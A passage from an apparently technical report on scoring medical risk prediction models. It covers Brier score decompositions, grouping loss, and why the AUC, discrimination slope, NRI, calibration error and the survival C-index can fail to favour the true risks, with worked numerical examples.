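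Miscalibration can cancel the whole benefit of good discrimination. Halving the predicted risks adds a miscalibration penalty equal to 94% of the Brier resolution, so the model scores barely better than predicting 25% for everyone. Quartering them makes the penalty more than twice the resolution, and the model scores worse than that constant prediction. In this population, the penalty equals the resolution when the risks are multiplied by about 0.49.

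A low score does not by itself show good calibration, either. Under both rules, the halved model scores better than the moderately calibrated model that predicts the average for everyone, because the halved model's resolution slightly outweighs its miscalibration. Bröcker warns more generally that when forecasts are miscalibrated, one model's poor calibration can offset another's poor resolution, so we can't know in advance which will score better.

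Miscalibration at a single risk level can outweigh the benefit of a model's discrimination. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructed a forecast for events with six equally common true probabilities: 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecast was correct for the first five but gave 100% when the true probability was 55%. Its miscalibration (0.034) exceeded its resolution (0.029), so predicting the overall rate of 30% every time would have scored better.

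The same thing happens with real forecasts. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, examined 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger. The forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system they describe as world-leading, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the overall frequency of rain. A statistically corrected version scored 0.232. The correction reduced the estimated discrimination term from 0.044 to 0.030, but it reduced miscalibration by more, from 0.066 to 0.018.

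### The scaled Brier score

The scaled Brier score is a skill score that uses the overall event rate as its reference forecast:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ Brier score of the overall event rate)

In *The index of prediction accuracy*, Kattan and Gerds (2018) promote this measure for medical use under that name, often shortened to IPA. Higher values are better, and a negative value means the model did worse than predicting the overall event rate for everyone.

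Murphy's decomposition implies that the scaled score is the difference between resolution and miscalibration, divided by uncertainty. In the two-group population, it is 0.12 for the true risks, about 0.007 for the halved risks, 0 for the average and −0.135 for the quartered risks. No model that uses only group membership can have an expected scaled score above 0.12 in this population. A scaled score of 0.12 may therefore come from a perfect model or a poor one, depending on how informative the available predictors are.

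Kattan and Gerds value the measure partly because it separates useless models from harmful ones. They compare a model that predicts the overall event rate for everyone with one that predicts a random number between 0 and 1 and one that predicts either 0 or 1 at random. None of them discriminates, but the random predictions could lead doctors to treat or withhold treatment for no reason. In our population, the models' expected scaled scores are 0, −0.78 and −1.67, respectively, if the second model draws its predictions uniformly and the third chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability.

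Their real example is a model that predicts whether prostate cancer will progress within a year in patients whose doctors are monitoring the disease. In 80 patients held back for testing, the model had a Brier score of 0.162, compared with 0.174 for predicting the overall event rate for every patient, which gives the model a scaled score of about 7%. They caution that the results depended considerably on how they happened to split the data.

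The scaled score depends on prevalence, the overall event rate in the population, even though it is divided by a reference score that is lower for rare events. Suppose the event in our two-group population became ten times rarer, so that the true risks were 1% and 4%. People in the higher-risk half would still have four times the risk of the others, and a model that gave the true risks would still be perfect. Its Brier score would fall from 0.165 to 0.024, which looks better, but its scaled score would fall from 0.12 to 0.009, which looks much worse. Kattan and Gerds therefore advise against comparing scaled scores across studies or populations.

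The problem does not arise when models are compared on a single test set, because they all have the same reference score and the scaled score ranks them exactly as the Brier score does. Van Calster and colleagues class the scaled score as strictly proper. As with other skill scores, this is only approximately true if the reference score is calculated from the test outcomes.

Resolution also depends on the reference forecast. Siegert argues that the reference should be the forecast people would use if the model were unavailable, and that the overall average is often too easy to beat. In forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009, scored with the CRPS, the resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution. It was only 0.043 degrees against a simple forecast based on the previous summer, because summers were getting warmer and the simple forecast also reflected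 that trend.

### Estimating miscalibration and resolution

The decomposition is easy to calculate when a model makes only a few distinct predictions. But most risk models give almost every patient a different prediction, so grouping patients by prediction usually leaves one person in each group, with an event rate of 0 or 1. If we applied Murphy's formula to those groups, the miscalibration would equal the entire Brier score and the resolution would equal the uncertainty, even for a perfect model.

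Researchers usually put similar predictions into bins. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) showed that the three terms of the decomposition then generally don't add up to the Brier score, and that two more are needed to account for variation inside bins. In 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than normal, the Brier score was 0.19, but the sum of the three binned terms was up to 25% higher when there were few bins. Siegert explains that calculating the terms from each bin's average prediction decomposes the score of a different, coarser set of forecasts.

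Binning also biases the terms themselves. Wide bins hide miscalibration because predictions that are too high can cancel those that are too low. Bins with few people exaggerate it because chance moves the observed event rate away from the true one. In a bin of n people with a true event rate of c, chance alone adds c(1 − c)/n to the expected squared gap between the predicted and observed rates. If a model correctly predicts a 25% risk for 20 people, the expected estimate of its miscalibration is 0.0094, nearly half the miscalibration produced by halving all the risks in our example.

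Ferro and Fricker proposed a correction in 2012 that estimates this noise in each bin and subtracts it. Siegert tested it on the forecast with six probabilities, using 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts. The uncorrected estimates of miscalibration and resolution were both too high by 0.0032 on average. After correction, they were too low by 0.0012 for miscalibration and 0.0003 for resolution. The correction cannot remove the bias completely, and it sometimes gives impossible negative values. The Brier score itself does not have this problem, because the excesses in miscalibration and resolution largely cancel.

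Dimitriadis and colleagues object to binning because the choice of bins is arbitrary. For one set of the Niamey forecasts, switching from 9 bins to 10 or 11 drastically changed the calibration plot. Their alternative, CORP, uses isotonic regression, which finds the recalibrated risks that best fit the outcomes without ever decreasing as the original predictions rise.

Suppose five patients have predicted risks of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and their outcomes in that order are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the second and third patients, although the predicted risk rises. The algorithm therefore pools those two patients and gives each their average outcome, 0.5. The recalibrated risks are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, which never decrease, so the algorithm stops. With more patients, it would keep merging neighbouring groups until no decrease remained.

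The Brier score is 0.196 for the original predictions, 0.100 for the recalibrated ones and 0.240 for predicting the overall event rate of 60% for everyone. Miscalibration is the original score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.096. Discrimination is the overall event rate's score minus the recalibrated score, or 0.140. Uncertainty is the overall event rate's score, 0.240. The original score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty, and neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative under any proper score. If there are only a few distinct predictions and the observed event rate never falls as the predictions rise, the terms for the Brier score equal those in Murphy's decomposition.

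The method assumes that people with higher predictions do not have lower event rates. For the model that swapped our two groups, isotonic regression would pool everyone at 25% and give a discrimination of zero, whereas Murphy's resolution would be 0.0225. Zero is arguably the more useful answer, since nobody would want to rank patients with such a model.

CORP removes the choice of bins, but it still fits the recalibrated risks to the same outcomes used to judge them. In the five-patient example, almost half of the Brier score is attributed to miscalibration, but five outcomes are too few to support that conclusion.

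Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate miscalibration by splitting the test set into five parts, fitting a recalibration function on four and measuring how much it improves the score on the fifth, then repeating this for each part. No recalibration function can improve the expected score by more than the true miscalibration, so an imperfect function gives an estimate that is too low on average. Fitting and measuring on the same data usually gives an estimate that is too high. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of miscalibration exists, even in a very simple setting.

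One study compared 17 estimators of miscalibration using the predictions of 176 real yes-or-no classifiers. It simulated new outcomes from known event rates, which gave the true miscalibration. Most methods that fitted and judged on the same data overestimated the average absolute gap in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. The study's own held-out versions did so in 13% to 34%. For the squared gap, the term in the Brier decomposition, the study's main method was the most accurate, yet its median estimate was only 37% of the true value. Many of the classifiers were already well calibrated, which is where estimation is hardest. A small estimate of miscalibration is therefore weak evidence that a model is almost perfectly calibrated.

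*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports that existing estimates of miscalibration also changed with the number of test cases, which made them unreliable for judging whether recalibration had helped. An upper bound based on a proper score was more stable, but such bounds can be very loose. For example, the Brier score is an upper bound on miscalibration because the average of c(1 − c) is never negative. For the true risks in our population, the Brier score is 0.165 although the miscalibration is zero.

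Even a rough estimate of the split can be useful during training. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues fitted a simple recalibration function after each round of training neural networks, to track miscalibration and the remaining loss separately. The two reached their lowest values at different times, so stopping when the total score was lowest minimized neither. Berta and colleagues recommend stopping when the remaining loss is lowest and then recalibrating, because recalibration can correct miscalibration but cannot restore lost resolution.

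### Grouping loss

Recalibration gives the same new risk to everyone who had the same old one. If those people have different true risks, some error remains, which researchers call the grouping loss. With r for a person's true risk given the available predictors, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write the expected Brier score as

Brier score = average of (q − c)² + average of (c − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

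The score splits into miscalibration, grouping loss and the irreducible loss that remains when a model gives the true risks. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado derive the same split for other proper scores, using each score's divergence and entropy.

Two models with similar Brier scores can have different faults. The halved risks have a miscalibration of 0.0213 and no grouping loss, so recalibration would lower their score from 0.1863 to 0.1650. The model that predicts the average for everyone has no miscalibration and a grouping loss of 0.0225, so recalibration would leave its score at 0.1875. To improve that model, researchers would have to make it use information about each person's group.

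Grouping loss is the gap between moderate and strong calibration, and a calibration plot cannot show it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a cancer model that predicts 60% for a group of people, of whom 60% have cancer. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups were the same size, every prediction would differ from its subgroup's cancer rate by 40 percentage points, and the grouping loss would be 0.16 with no miscalibration.

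The irreducible loss depends on the predictors available, and adding predictors can lower it. A new blood test might show that people with the same recorded characteristics have different risks, and Charpentier and Fernandes Machado add a further term for such differences. Without knowing the true risks, we can't tell from the total score how much a better model would help. As Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out, a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 might be giving the best possible probabilities, or it might be doing poorly on outcomes that are almost entirely predictable.

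Researchers can nevertheless estimate a lower limit for the grouping loss by splitting people with similar predictions according to other characteristics and comparing the event rates. Suppose a model predicts 70% for a group and 70% have the event, but the rate is 60% in one half and 80% in the other. The grouping loss among these people is then at least 0.1² = 0.01, and it may be higher because true risks can also vary within each half.

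Chance exaggerates these differences in small subgroups, so the method corrects for noise. It also corrects for binning, which puts people with different predictions together and so inflates the estimated grouping loss by counting differences already reflected in the predictions. Using this method, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

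## Why rank-based measures do not reward calibration

Researchers often measure discrimination on its own, with the AUC. To calculate it, we pair every person who had the event with every person who did not. A pair counts as 1 if the person with the event had the higher predicted risk, as ½ if the two predictions were equal and as 0 otherwise. The AUC is the average over all pairs. Higher values are better, unlike the losses discussed so far.

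Among the 2,000 people in the two-group population, 500 have the event and 1,500 do not, which makes 750,000 pairs. In 400 × 900 = 360,000 of them, the person with the event comes from the higher-risk half and the other person from the lower-risk half. In 100 × 600 = 60,000, the reverse is true. In the remaining 330,000, both people come from the same half and have the same predicted risk, so each pair counts as half. The true risks have an AUC of (360,000 + 165,000) / 750,000 = 0.70. The counts are the same for the halved and quartered risks, so their AUC is also 0.70. If a model predicts 25% for everyone, every pair is tied and the AUC is 0.50.

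### Distorted risks with the same AUC

Suppose we replace every predicted risk q with g(q), where g is strictly increasing. Any two people's predictions stay in the same order, and tied predictions stay tied. Each pair therefore contributes the same amount to the AUC as before, so the AUC cannot change. Halving every risk is one of infinitely many such transformations.

It follows that the true risks can never be the only predictions with the best AUC. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove this by halving the predictions, which gives a different set of probabilities with the same AUC. (If all the predictions are zero, halving does nothing, so they use (1 + q)/2 for that case.)

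Prati and Johari also show that making any number of copies of everyone who had the event does not change the AUC. Suppose we count each person with the event three times, so that events and non-events are equally common. The event rates in the two halves rise from 10% and 40% to 25% and 67%. A model that still predicts 10% and 40% now underestimates risk in both halves, but its AUC is still 0.70. A model can therefore have the same AUC at a hospital where the disease is much more common, even though its predicted risks are too low there.

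Some researchers prefer the area under the precision–recall curve when events are rare. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the event, and recall is the share of people with the event whom the model flags. This area depends on how common the event is, but Van Calster and colleagues point out that it too uses only the order of the predictions. In their simulation, the area was 0.566 for the true risks and for every distortion that preserved their order.

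### Why no model beats the true risks

No model can have a higher AUC than the true risks given the same predictors. In *The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks*, Blanche, Kattan and Gerds (2019) prove this using the ROC curve and credit the proof to McIntosh and Pepe. Suppose we flag everyone whose predicted risk is above a threshold. The sensitivity is the share of people with the event whom we flag, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the event whom we flag. Both rise from 0 to 1 as we lower the threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, and the AUC is the area under this curve.

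Using the true risks in our population, we first flag nobody, then the higher-risk half, then everyone. Flagging the higher-risk half finds 400 of the 500 people with the event but also flags 600 of the 1,500 without it. The curve runs in straight lines from (0, 0) through (0.4, 0.8) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.16 + 0.54 = 0.70, as before.

The highest possible ROC curve has the greatest achievable sensitivity at each false positive rate. Let f₁(z) be the share of people with the event who have predictor values z, and f₀(z) the share of people without the event who have them. Flagging everyone with values z adds f₁(z) to the sensitivity and f₀(z) to the false positive rate. We should therefore flag people in decreasing order of the likelihood ratio, f₁(z)/f₀(z), until we reach the false positive rate we will accept. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing.

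The order of the likelihood ratios is also the order of the true risks. If r is the true risk of people with predictor values z and m is the overall event rate, Bayes' theorem gives

r/(1 − r) = m/(1 − m) × f₁(z)/f₀(z)

so a higher likelihood ratio always means a higher risk. In the example, the likelihood ratios are 0.8/0.4 = 2 and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, and the overall odds are 1/3. Multiplying gives odds of 2/3 and 1/9, which are risks of 40% and 10%. The ROC curve of the true risks is therefore at least as high as any other model's at every false positive rate, and the area under it is at least as large. A model with an informative extra predictor could do better, but no model that knows only which half a person belongs to can have an AUC above 0.70.

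This proof applies to the AUC in a whole population. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, shows that on a finite test set, ranking people by true risk may not give the highest expected AUC if their outcomes depend on each other. In Byrne's example, there are four people and three possible results. With probability 1/2 the first two have the event, with probability 7/16 only the third does, and with probability 1/16 only the fourth does. Ranking by true risk puts the first two people at the top and gives an expected AUC of 31/48, but moving the third person above them raises it to 33/48. This happens because the AUC is an average over pairs of one person with the event and one without. Each pair counts for a quarter of the AUC when two people have the event, because there are four pairs, and for a third when only one does, because there are three.

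Byrne calls the example "rather contrived", and it can't arise when outcomes are independent. For two people with true risks r₁ and r₂, the chance that only the first has the event is r₁(1 − r₂), and the chance that only the second does is r₂(1 − r₁). The difference is r₁ − r₂, so ranking the person with the higher risk first is always best. Byrne proves that the true order is also best when the number of events is known in advance, as in a Kaggle contest where competitors were told that exactly half of 8,960 outcomes were positive. Independence is a reasonable approximation for most medical test sets, though I would not assume it for an infection spreading through a ward.

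### "Proper" and "semi-proper"

In this report's terms, the AUC is proper but not strictly proper. Van Calster and colleagues call such measures "semi-proper". Blanche and colleagues call the AUC "proper", meaning only that no other function of the predictors has a higher AUC than the true risk. Byrne writes that the AUC is not generally proper, because outcomes in a test set can be dependent. These papers agree on the mathematics but define "proper" differently, so it helps to check which definition a paper uses.

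The AUC also isn't a scoring rule in the sense defined earlier, because it needs at least two people.

### The case for the AUC

Defenders of the AUC reply that it was never meant to measure calibration. Van Calster and colleagues argue that a measure of discrimination should depend only on ranks, which would make the AUC's insensitivity to calibration an advantage. Poor discrimination suggests that a model needs better predictors, but recalibration may be enough to fix risks that are uniformly too high. The published version of their paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models to support medical decisions* (2025), still lists the AUC among the essential measures, alongside a calibration plot.

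Rank-based measures are also useful in practice because, as Byrne notes, we can use them to compare algorithms whose scores are not probabilities with models that produce probabilities.

I find this defence convincing as long as people read the AUC as a measure of ranking. The defence does not justify choosing between risk models on AUC alone. Van Calster and colleagues themselves say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

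### Hand's objection

The statistician David Hand thinks the AUC has a deeper fault. A doctor who uses a risk model to decide whom to treat can miss an event or treat someone unnecessarily, and the best threshold for treatment depends on how serious each mistake is. If we don't know how serious they are, we can average the loss over a range of plausible values. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) shows that the AUC amounts to such an average, but over a range that depends on the model being judged.

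Say that an unnecessary treatment costs t and a missed event costs 1 − t, so that it is worth treating anyone whose true risk is above t. If the doctor always uses the best threshold, and we draw t from the model's own calibrated predictions, the average loss per person is

2m(1 − m)(1 − AUC)

For the true risks in our population, t is 10% half the time and 40% the other half. A missed event therefore counts as nine times as serious as an unnecessary treatment half the time, and one and a half times as serious the other half. The lowest achievable losses are 0.075 and 0.15, which average 0.1125, matching the formula. For the model that predicts 25% for everyone, t is always 25%, a missed event counts as three times as serious, and the loss is 0.1875. Comparing AUCs of 0.70 and 0.50 therefore compares average losses that weight the two errors differently. Hand calls this nonsensical, since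 the harm of missing a cancer does not depend on which algorithm missed it.

Hand's alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every model. The default distribution gives the most weight to false positives and false negatives having nearly equal costs, which is a strange choice for much of medicine, though Hand advises researchers to use their own distribution if they have one. The H measure does not reward calibration either, because it is calculated with the best threshold for each set of costs. Halving all the predictions halves those thresholds and leaves the H measure unchanged.

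Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) gave the main reply to Hand's criticism in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. They point out that the probability of ranking a random pair correctly means the same thing for every model, so the criticism applies only when people use the AUC to summarise the quality of decisions. Even then, they argue, the problem comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. If we instead use the predicted risk of a randomly chosen person as the threshold, and separately draw the costs from a uniform distribution, the expected loss falls linearly as the AUC rises, and the distribution of costs is the same for every model.

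Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...?*, were not persuaded. They drop costs altogether and consider the proportion of people whom a model classifies correctly. If we draw the threshold from the model's own scores, the expected proportion is

m²/2 + (1 − m)²/2 + 2m(1 − m) × AUC

This is 1 minus the expected loss that Flach and colleagues derived, so the two sides agree on the equation but disagree about what it means. Flach and colleagues argue that picking a random person is the same procedure whichever model we use. Hand and Anagnostopoulos object that the procedure produces different thresholds for different models, when the probability at which we would act should depend only on the problem.

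I think Hand and Anagnostopoulos have the stronger argument for treatment decisions, because we don't need to predict the performance of a doctor who picks a threshold without regard to costs. But they concede that if a screening programme has places for a fixed proportion of people, the threshold has to vary between models, and the AUC is coherent. Even then, the AUC gives equal weight to every possible proportion, which they consider seldom if ever appropriate. Neither side disputes that the AUC measures how well a model ranks pairs.

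### Measures that favour wrong risks

In a whole population, a wrong model can never have a better AUC than the true risks, but it can score better on several other popular measures. The table compares the AUC with three of these measures, explained below, and adds a model that predicts 0% for the lower-risk half and 100% for the higher-risk half. Accuracy is the share of people classified correctly when we label a predicted risk of 20% or more as "high".

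| Model | AUC | Discrimination slope | Accuracy at 20% | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.70 | 0.12 | 65% | 0 |
| Halved risks | 0.70 | 0.06 | 65% | 0.125 |
| Quartered risks | 0.70 | 0.03 | 75% | 0.188 |
| Average for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 0% and 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 65% | 0.350 |

The discrimination slope is the average predicted risk among people with the event minus the average among people without it. For the true risks, these averages are 0.34 and 0.22, so the slope is 0.12. For the forecasts of 0% and 100%, they are 0.80 and 0.40, so the slope is 0.40. These forecasts have a slope more than three times as high as the true risks, even though their Brier score is worse (0.35 compared with 0.165).

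The algebra shows why. If r is the true risk and q the predicted risk, the slope equals

average of q(r − m) / (m(1 − m))

For each person this is a straight line in q, so the best forecast is always at one end, as with absolute error. It is 100% for anyone whose risk is above the overall event rate and 0% for anyone whose risk is below it. Van Calster and colleagues found the same thing in 2,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. The true risks had an average slope of 0.163, while a model that pushed risks above the overall event rate towards 1 and risks below it towards 0 had a slope of 0.320.

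Researchers often judge whether a new biomarker improves an existing model by the difference in slope between the two models, called the integrated discrimination improvement (IDI). *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (2018) equates the IDI with the difference in Brier scores divided by m(1 − m). This equality holds when both models are calibrated but fails badly when they are not. The true risks have a slope and a scaled Brier score that are both 0.12, while the forecasts of 0% and 100% have a slope of 0.40 and a scaled Brier score of −0.87.

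The net reclassification index, or NRI, has the same weakness. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* (2025) explains that the index is based on the idea that a useful marker should raise the predicted risks of people who go on to have the event and lower those of people who don't. The original version counts moves between risk categories, and a later version counts any change in predicted risk. Among people with the event, we subtract the proportion whose risk went down from the proportion whose risk went up. We do the reverse among people without the event, and the NRI is the sum of the two differences.

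Suppose the predictions equal the true risks, and we change them from 10% to 9% and from 40% to 41%. Of the people with the event, 80% move up and 20% move down, which contributes 0.60. Of the people without it, 60% move down and 40% move up, which contributes 0.20. The version of the NRI that counts any change is therefore 0.80, on a scale from −2 to 2, even though every prediction is now worse.

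Hilden and Gerds warned in *A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (2014) that poorly calibrated models can look advantageous under both the IDI and the NRI. Testing on new data does not solve the problem. In *The Net Reclassification Index (NRI)* (2015), Pepe, Fan and colleagues fitted risk models to training data and found that the NRI on a large independent test set was likely to be positive even when the new marker carried no information. A positive NRI is therefore poor evidence that a marker is worth measuring.

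Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it is misleading when the threshold implies that one is worse than the other. At a threshold of 20%, using the true risks labels the higher-risk half as high risk and classifies 1,300 of the 2,000 people correctly. Using the quartered risks labels nobody as high risk and classifies 1,500 correctly. But a 20% threshold makes sense only if missing an event is four times as bad as treating someone unnecessarily. If we count each missed event four times, the weighted total of mistakes is 4 × 100 + 600 = 1,000 for the true risks and 4 × 500 = 2,000 for the quartered risks.

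Accuracy at a 50% threshold is equivalent to the zero-one score, which is proper. Van Calster and colleagues found that some other classification measures are also proper when the threshold equals the overall event rate. Doctors rarely have reason to use either threshold. In the simulation, which used a 10% threshold, the true risks had an accuracy of 41%, while one badly distorted model had 74%.

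### Measuring calibration alone

If measures of discrimination can't identify the true risks, we might measure calibration instead. To compute the expected calibration error, we group people with similar predictions, take the absolute difference between the average prediction and the event rate in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. For the halved risks, the differences are 5 and 20 percentage points, so the error is 0.125.

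The expected calibration error is zero for both the true risks and the model that predicts 25% for everyone, so it can't distinguish the true risks from a forecast that gives doctors no information about who is at higher risk. The AUC has the opposite problem, since it can't distinguish the true risks from the quartered ones.

On a finite test set, the uninformative model can have the lower expected calibration error. Suppose we test both models on 100 people from each half. We then compare predicted and observed event rates in two groups of 100 for the true risks, but in one group of 200 for the constant forecast. Chance moves the observed rates further from the true ones in the smaller groups, so the expected calibration error averages about 0.031 for the true risks and 0.023 for the constant forecast.

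Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless call the expected calibration error "strictly proper", along with two related measures that use a smooth calibration curve. They use the term more loosely than this report does. In their simulation, the true risks had the lowest error of 11 models, but none of the other ten predicted the average risk for everyone.

In a whole population, the AUC and the calibration error together identify the true risks. Giving two people with different true risks the same prediction lowers the AUC, so a model with the highest possible AUC gives the same prediction only to people with the same risk. If the model is also perfectly calibrated, that prediction must equal their risk. But with real models, we don't know the highest possible AUC, and one model may have the better AUC while another has the better calibration. We can't determine from these two numbers how much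 of one to give up for the other, whereas a strictly proper score puts both on a single scale.

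## Why the concordance index can prefer a wrong survival model

For survival data, researchers usually measure discrimination with the concordance index, or C-index, though Lillelund and colleagues consider it heavily overused. Frank Harrell and colleagues introduced it in 1982 as an extension of the AUC. It is the proportion of usable pairs in which the person with the earlier event had the higher predicted risk. A pair with tied predictions usually counts as half, and higher values are better.

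In a whole population, no model can have a higher AUC than the true risks. But when the aim is to predict risk at a fixed horizon, a wrong model can have a higher C-index than the true risks, even with unlimited data and no censoring.

### Usable pairs

A pair of people is usable if we know who had the event first, so the shorter of their two follow-up times must end in an event. Suppose a model predicts the five-year risk of death for four patients.

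| Patient | What the study recorded | Predicted five-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died after 1 year | 50% |
| 2 | Left the study after 2 years | 20% |
| 3 | Died after 4 years | 30% |
| 4 | Still alive after 6 years | 40% |

Patient 1 died while the other three were still under observation, which gives three usable pairs. Patient 3 died before patient 4's follow-up ended, which gives a fourth. We don't know whether patient 2 died before patients 3 and 4, so those two pairs are unusable. The predictions put three of the four usable pairs in the right order, so the C-index is 0.75.

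The AUC at a given horizon compares people who had the event by then with people who were still event-free. At five years, patients 1 and 3 had died, patient 4 had not, and patient 2's status is unknown. That leaves two pairs, 1 with 4 and 3 with 4. The model ranks only the first correctly, so the AUC is 0.5. With more patients, researchers would use censoring weights to account for people like patient 2. The C-index counts the pair of patients 1 and 3, but the AUC does not, because both had died by year five.

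For two random people with predicted risks R₁ and R₂ and event times T₁ and T₂, and leaving ties aside, the two measures are

C-index = P(R₁ > R₂ given that T₁ < T₂)

AUC at horizon t = P(R₁ > R₂ given that T₁ ≤ t and T₂ > t)

Harrell's estimator of the C-index has a flaw that Uno, Cai and colleagues (2009) tried to correct in *On The C-Statistics For Evaluating Overall Adequacy Of Risk Prediction Procedures*. The estimator can use a pair whose first event happens at time s only if both people are still under observation then. If censoring is independent, the probability of that is G(s)², where G(s) is the probability that one person remains uncensored until s. Late events are therefore under-represented, and two studies of the same population can get different C-indices for the same model because their follow-up differed.

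Uno and colleagues weight each usable pair by 1/G(s)². If half of participants would have left by year four, a pair whose first event happens at year four counts four times. The weights become very large when few people remain, so the method ignores pairs whose first event comes after a chosen cut-off. In 3,087 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, most with 10 to 13 years of follow-up, the weighted and unweighted estimates were both about 0.75 with cut-offs of 8, 10 and 12 years. With a cut-off of 14 years, the standard error of the weighted estimate was markedly larger.

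The weights correct for censoring but not for the choice of cut-off. Brentnall and Cuzick (2016), in *Use of the concordance index for predictors of censored survival data*, point out that markers often become less predictive over time, in which case even the weighted C-index depends on the length of follow-up.

### Order of events and status at the horizon

Suppose 100 patients have surgery and 100 take a drug, and we follow all of them for five years. Forty surgery patients die in the first year and the other 60 survive past year five. Nobody in the drug group dies in the first four years, but 50 die in the fifth. The true five-year risks are therefore 40% for surgery and 50% for the drug. Suppose a wrong model predicts 50% for surgery and 40% for the drug.

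Each model gives all patients in a group the same predicted risk, so only pairs with one patient from each group can distinguish the models. The table sorts these 10,000 pairs by outcome.

| Surgery patient | Drug patient | Pairs | Ranking that the C-index rewards | Ranking that the AUC at five years rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in year 1 | Died in year 5 | 2,000 | Surgery higher | Pair not counted |
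| Died in year 1 | Survived | 2,000 | Surgery higher | Surgery higher |
| Survived | Died in year 5 | 3,000 | Drug higher | Drug higher |
| Survived | Survived | 3,000 | Pair not counted | Pair not counted |

In the C-index, 4,000 pairs support ranking surgery as riskier and 3,000 support ranking the drug as riskier. In the AUC at five years, 2,000 pairs support ranking surgery as riskier and 3,000 the drug. With the tied pairs within each group included, the C-index is 0.46 for the true risks and 0.54 for the wrong model, while the AUC at five years is 0.55 for the true risks and 0.45 for the wrong model.

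The reversal comes from the 2,000 pairs in which both patients died. For the purpose of predicting five-year risk, the two patients in each pair had the same outcome. But the C-index counts a pair as correctly ordered only if the model predicted a higher five-year risk for the surgery patient, who died earlier.

### The theorem of Blanche, Kattan and Gerds

Blanche and colleagues state that any measure of discrimination at a horizon t must, at a minimum, give no function of the predictors a higher score than the true t-year risk. Their theorem gives a condition under which the C-index meets this requirement.

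The true t-year risk has the highest possible C-index, for every horizon t within the follow-up period, if the ranking of people by hazard stays the same throughout follow-up. The hazard is the rate at which events occur at a given moment among people who are still event-free.

The proof splits the C-index by the time of the first event. For each time s, let A(s) be the probability that a person who has the event at s had a higher score than a person who is still event-free after s. The C-index is a weighted average of A(s) over time:

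C-index = ∫ A(s) w(s) ds

The weight w(s) depends on how common events are at time s and how many people are still event-free, but not on the model. By the same Neyman–Pearson argument that applies to the ordinary AUC, ranking people by their hazard at s gives the highest possible A(s). If the ranking by hazard is the same at all times, it maximises A(s) at every s and so maximises the average. It is also the ranking by t-year risk, because that risk is

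1 − exp(−total hazard up to t)

and a person whose hazard is always higher has a higher total.

If the ranking by hazard changes over time, no fixed ranking is best at every moment. The ranking with the highest C-index is a compromise that depends on when most events happen, and it may differ from the ranking by t-year risk. In the surgery example, surgery patients have the higher hazard in year one, but drug patients have the higher hazard in year five.

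Crossing hazards can cause this failure but don't always. If 80 drug patients had died in year five instead of 50, then 80 × 60 = 4,800 pairs would have been consistent with ranking the drug as riskier, against 4,000 with ranking surgery as riskier, and the C-index would have been higher for the ranking that matches the true risks.

The best-known model that satisfies the condition is the Cox proportional hazards model, which multiplies a hazard shared by everyone by a factor that depends on a person's predictors but not on time. But the condition must also hold in the population, where hazards may not be proportional, so researchers cannot meet it just by choosing a suitable model.

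The AUC at the horizon needs no such condition. It compares predictions with a yes-or-no outcome, whether the event has happened by time t, regardless of when. The proof for the ordinary AUC therefore applies directly.

### The Weibull counterexample

Blanche and colleagues also construct a population in which the C-index fails completely. Each person has a marker Z, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The probability of an event by time s is

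1 − exp(−s^k), where k = exp(Z)

This is a Weibull distribution whose shape depends on the marker. At s = 1, the value of s^k is 1 for every k, so everyone has the same risk, 1 − exp(−1), or 63%.

By time 0.1, 52% of people at the lower quartile of the marker have had the event, compared with almost nobody at the upper quartile. People with high marker values have nearly all their events around time 1, so the hazards cross.

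Everyone has the same true risk at time 1, so the true risks tie in every pair and their C-index is 50%. A Cox model that gives people with low marker values a higher risk has a C-index of 61.9% when follow-up ends at time 1.2. (The paper describes the ranking the other way round, but low values are associated with early events, so the figure must belong to this ranking.) The Cox model has the higher C-index even though its predicted risk at time 1 is wrong for almost everyone. Its AUC at time 1 is 50%, the same as for the true risks.

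In this example, the problem gets worse if we cut off the data at the horizon so that later events cannot influence the result. The marker's C-index rises to 67.9%, because the cut removes the events just after time 1, which mostly happen to people with high marker values.

The example is deliberately extreme and shows only that the failure can happen, not how often it does. Blanche and colleagues argue that effects that change over time are realistic in medicine, especially with long follow-up, and that tests for them often have little power. Researchers who use the C-index for five-year risks therefore rely on an assumption they usually can't verify.

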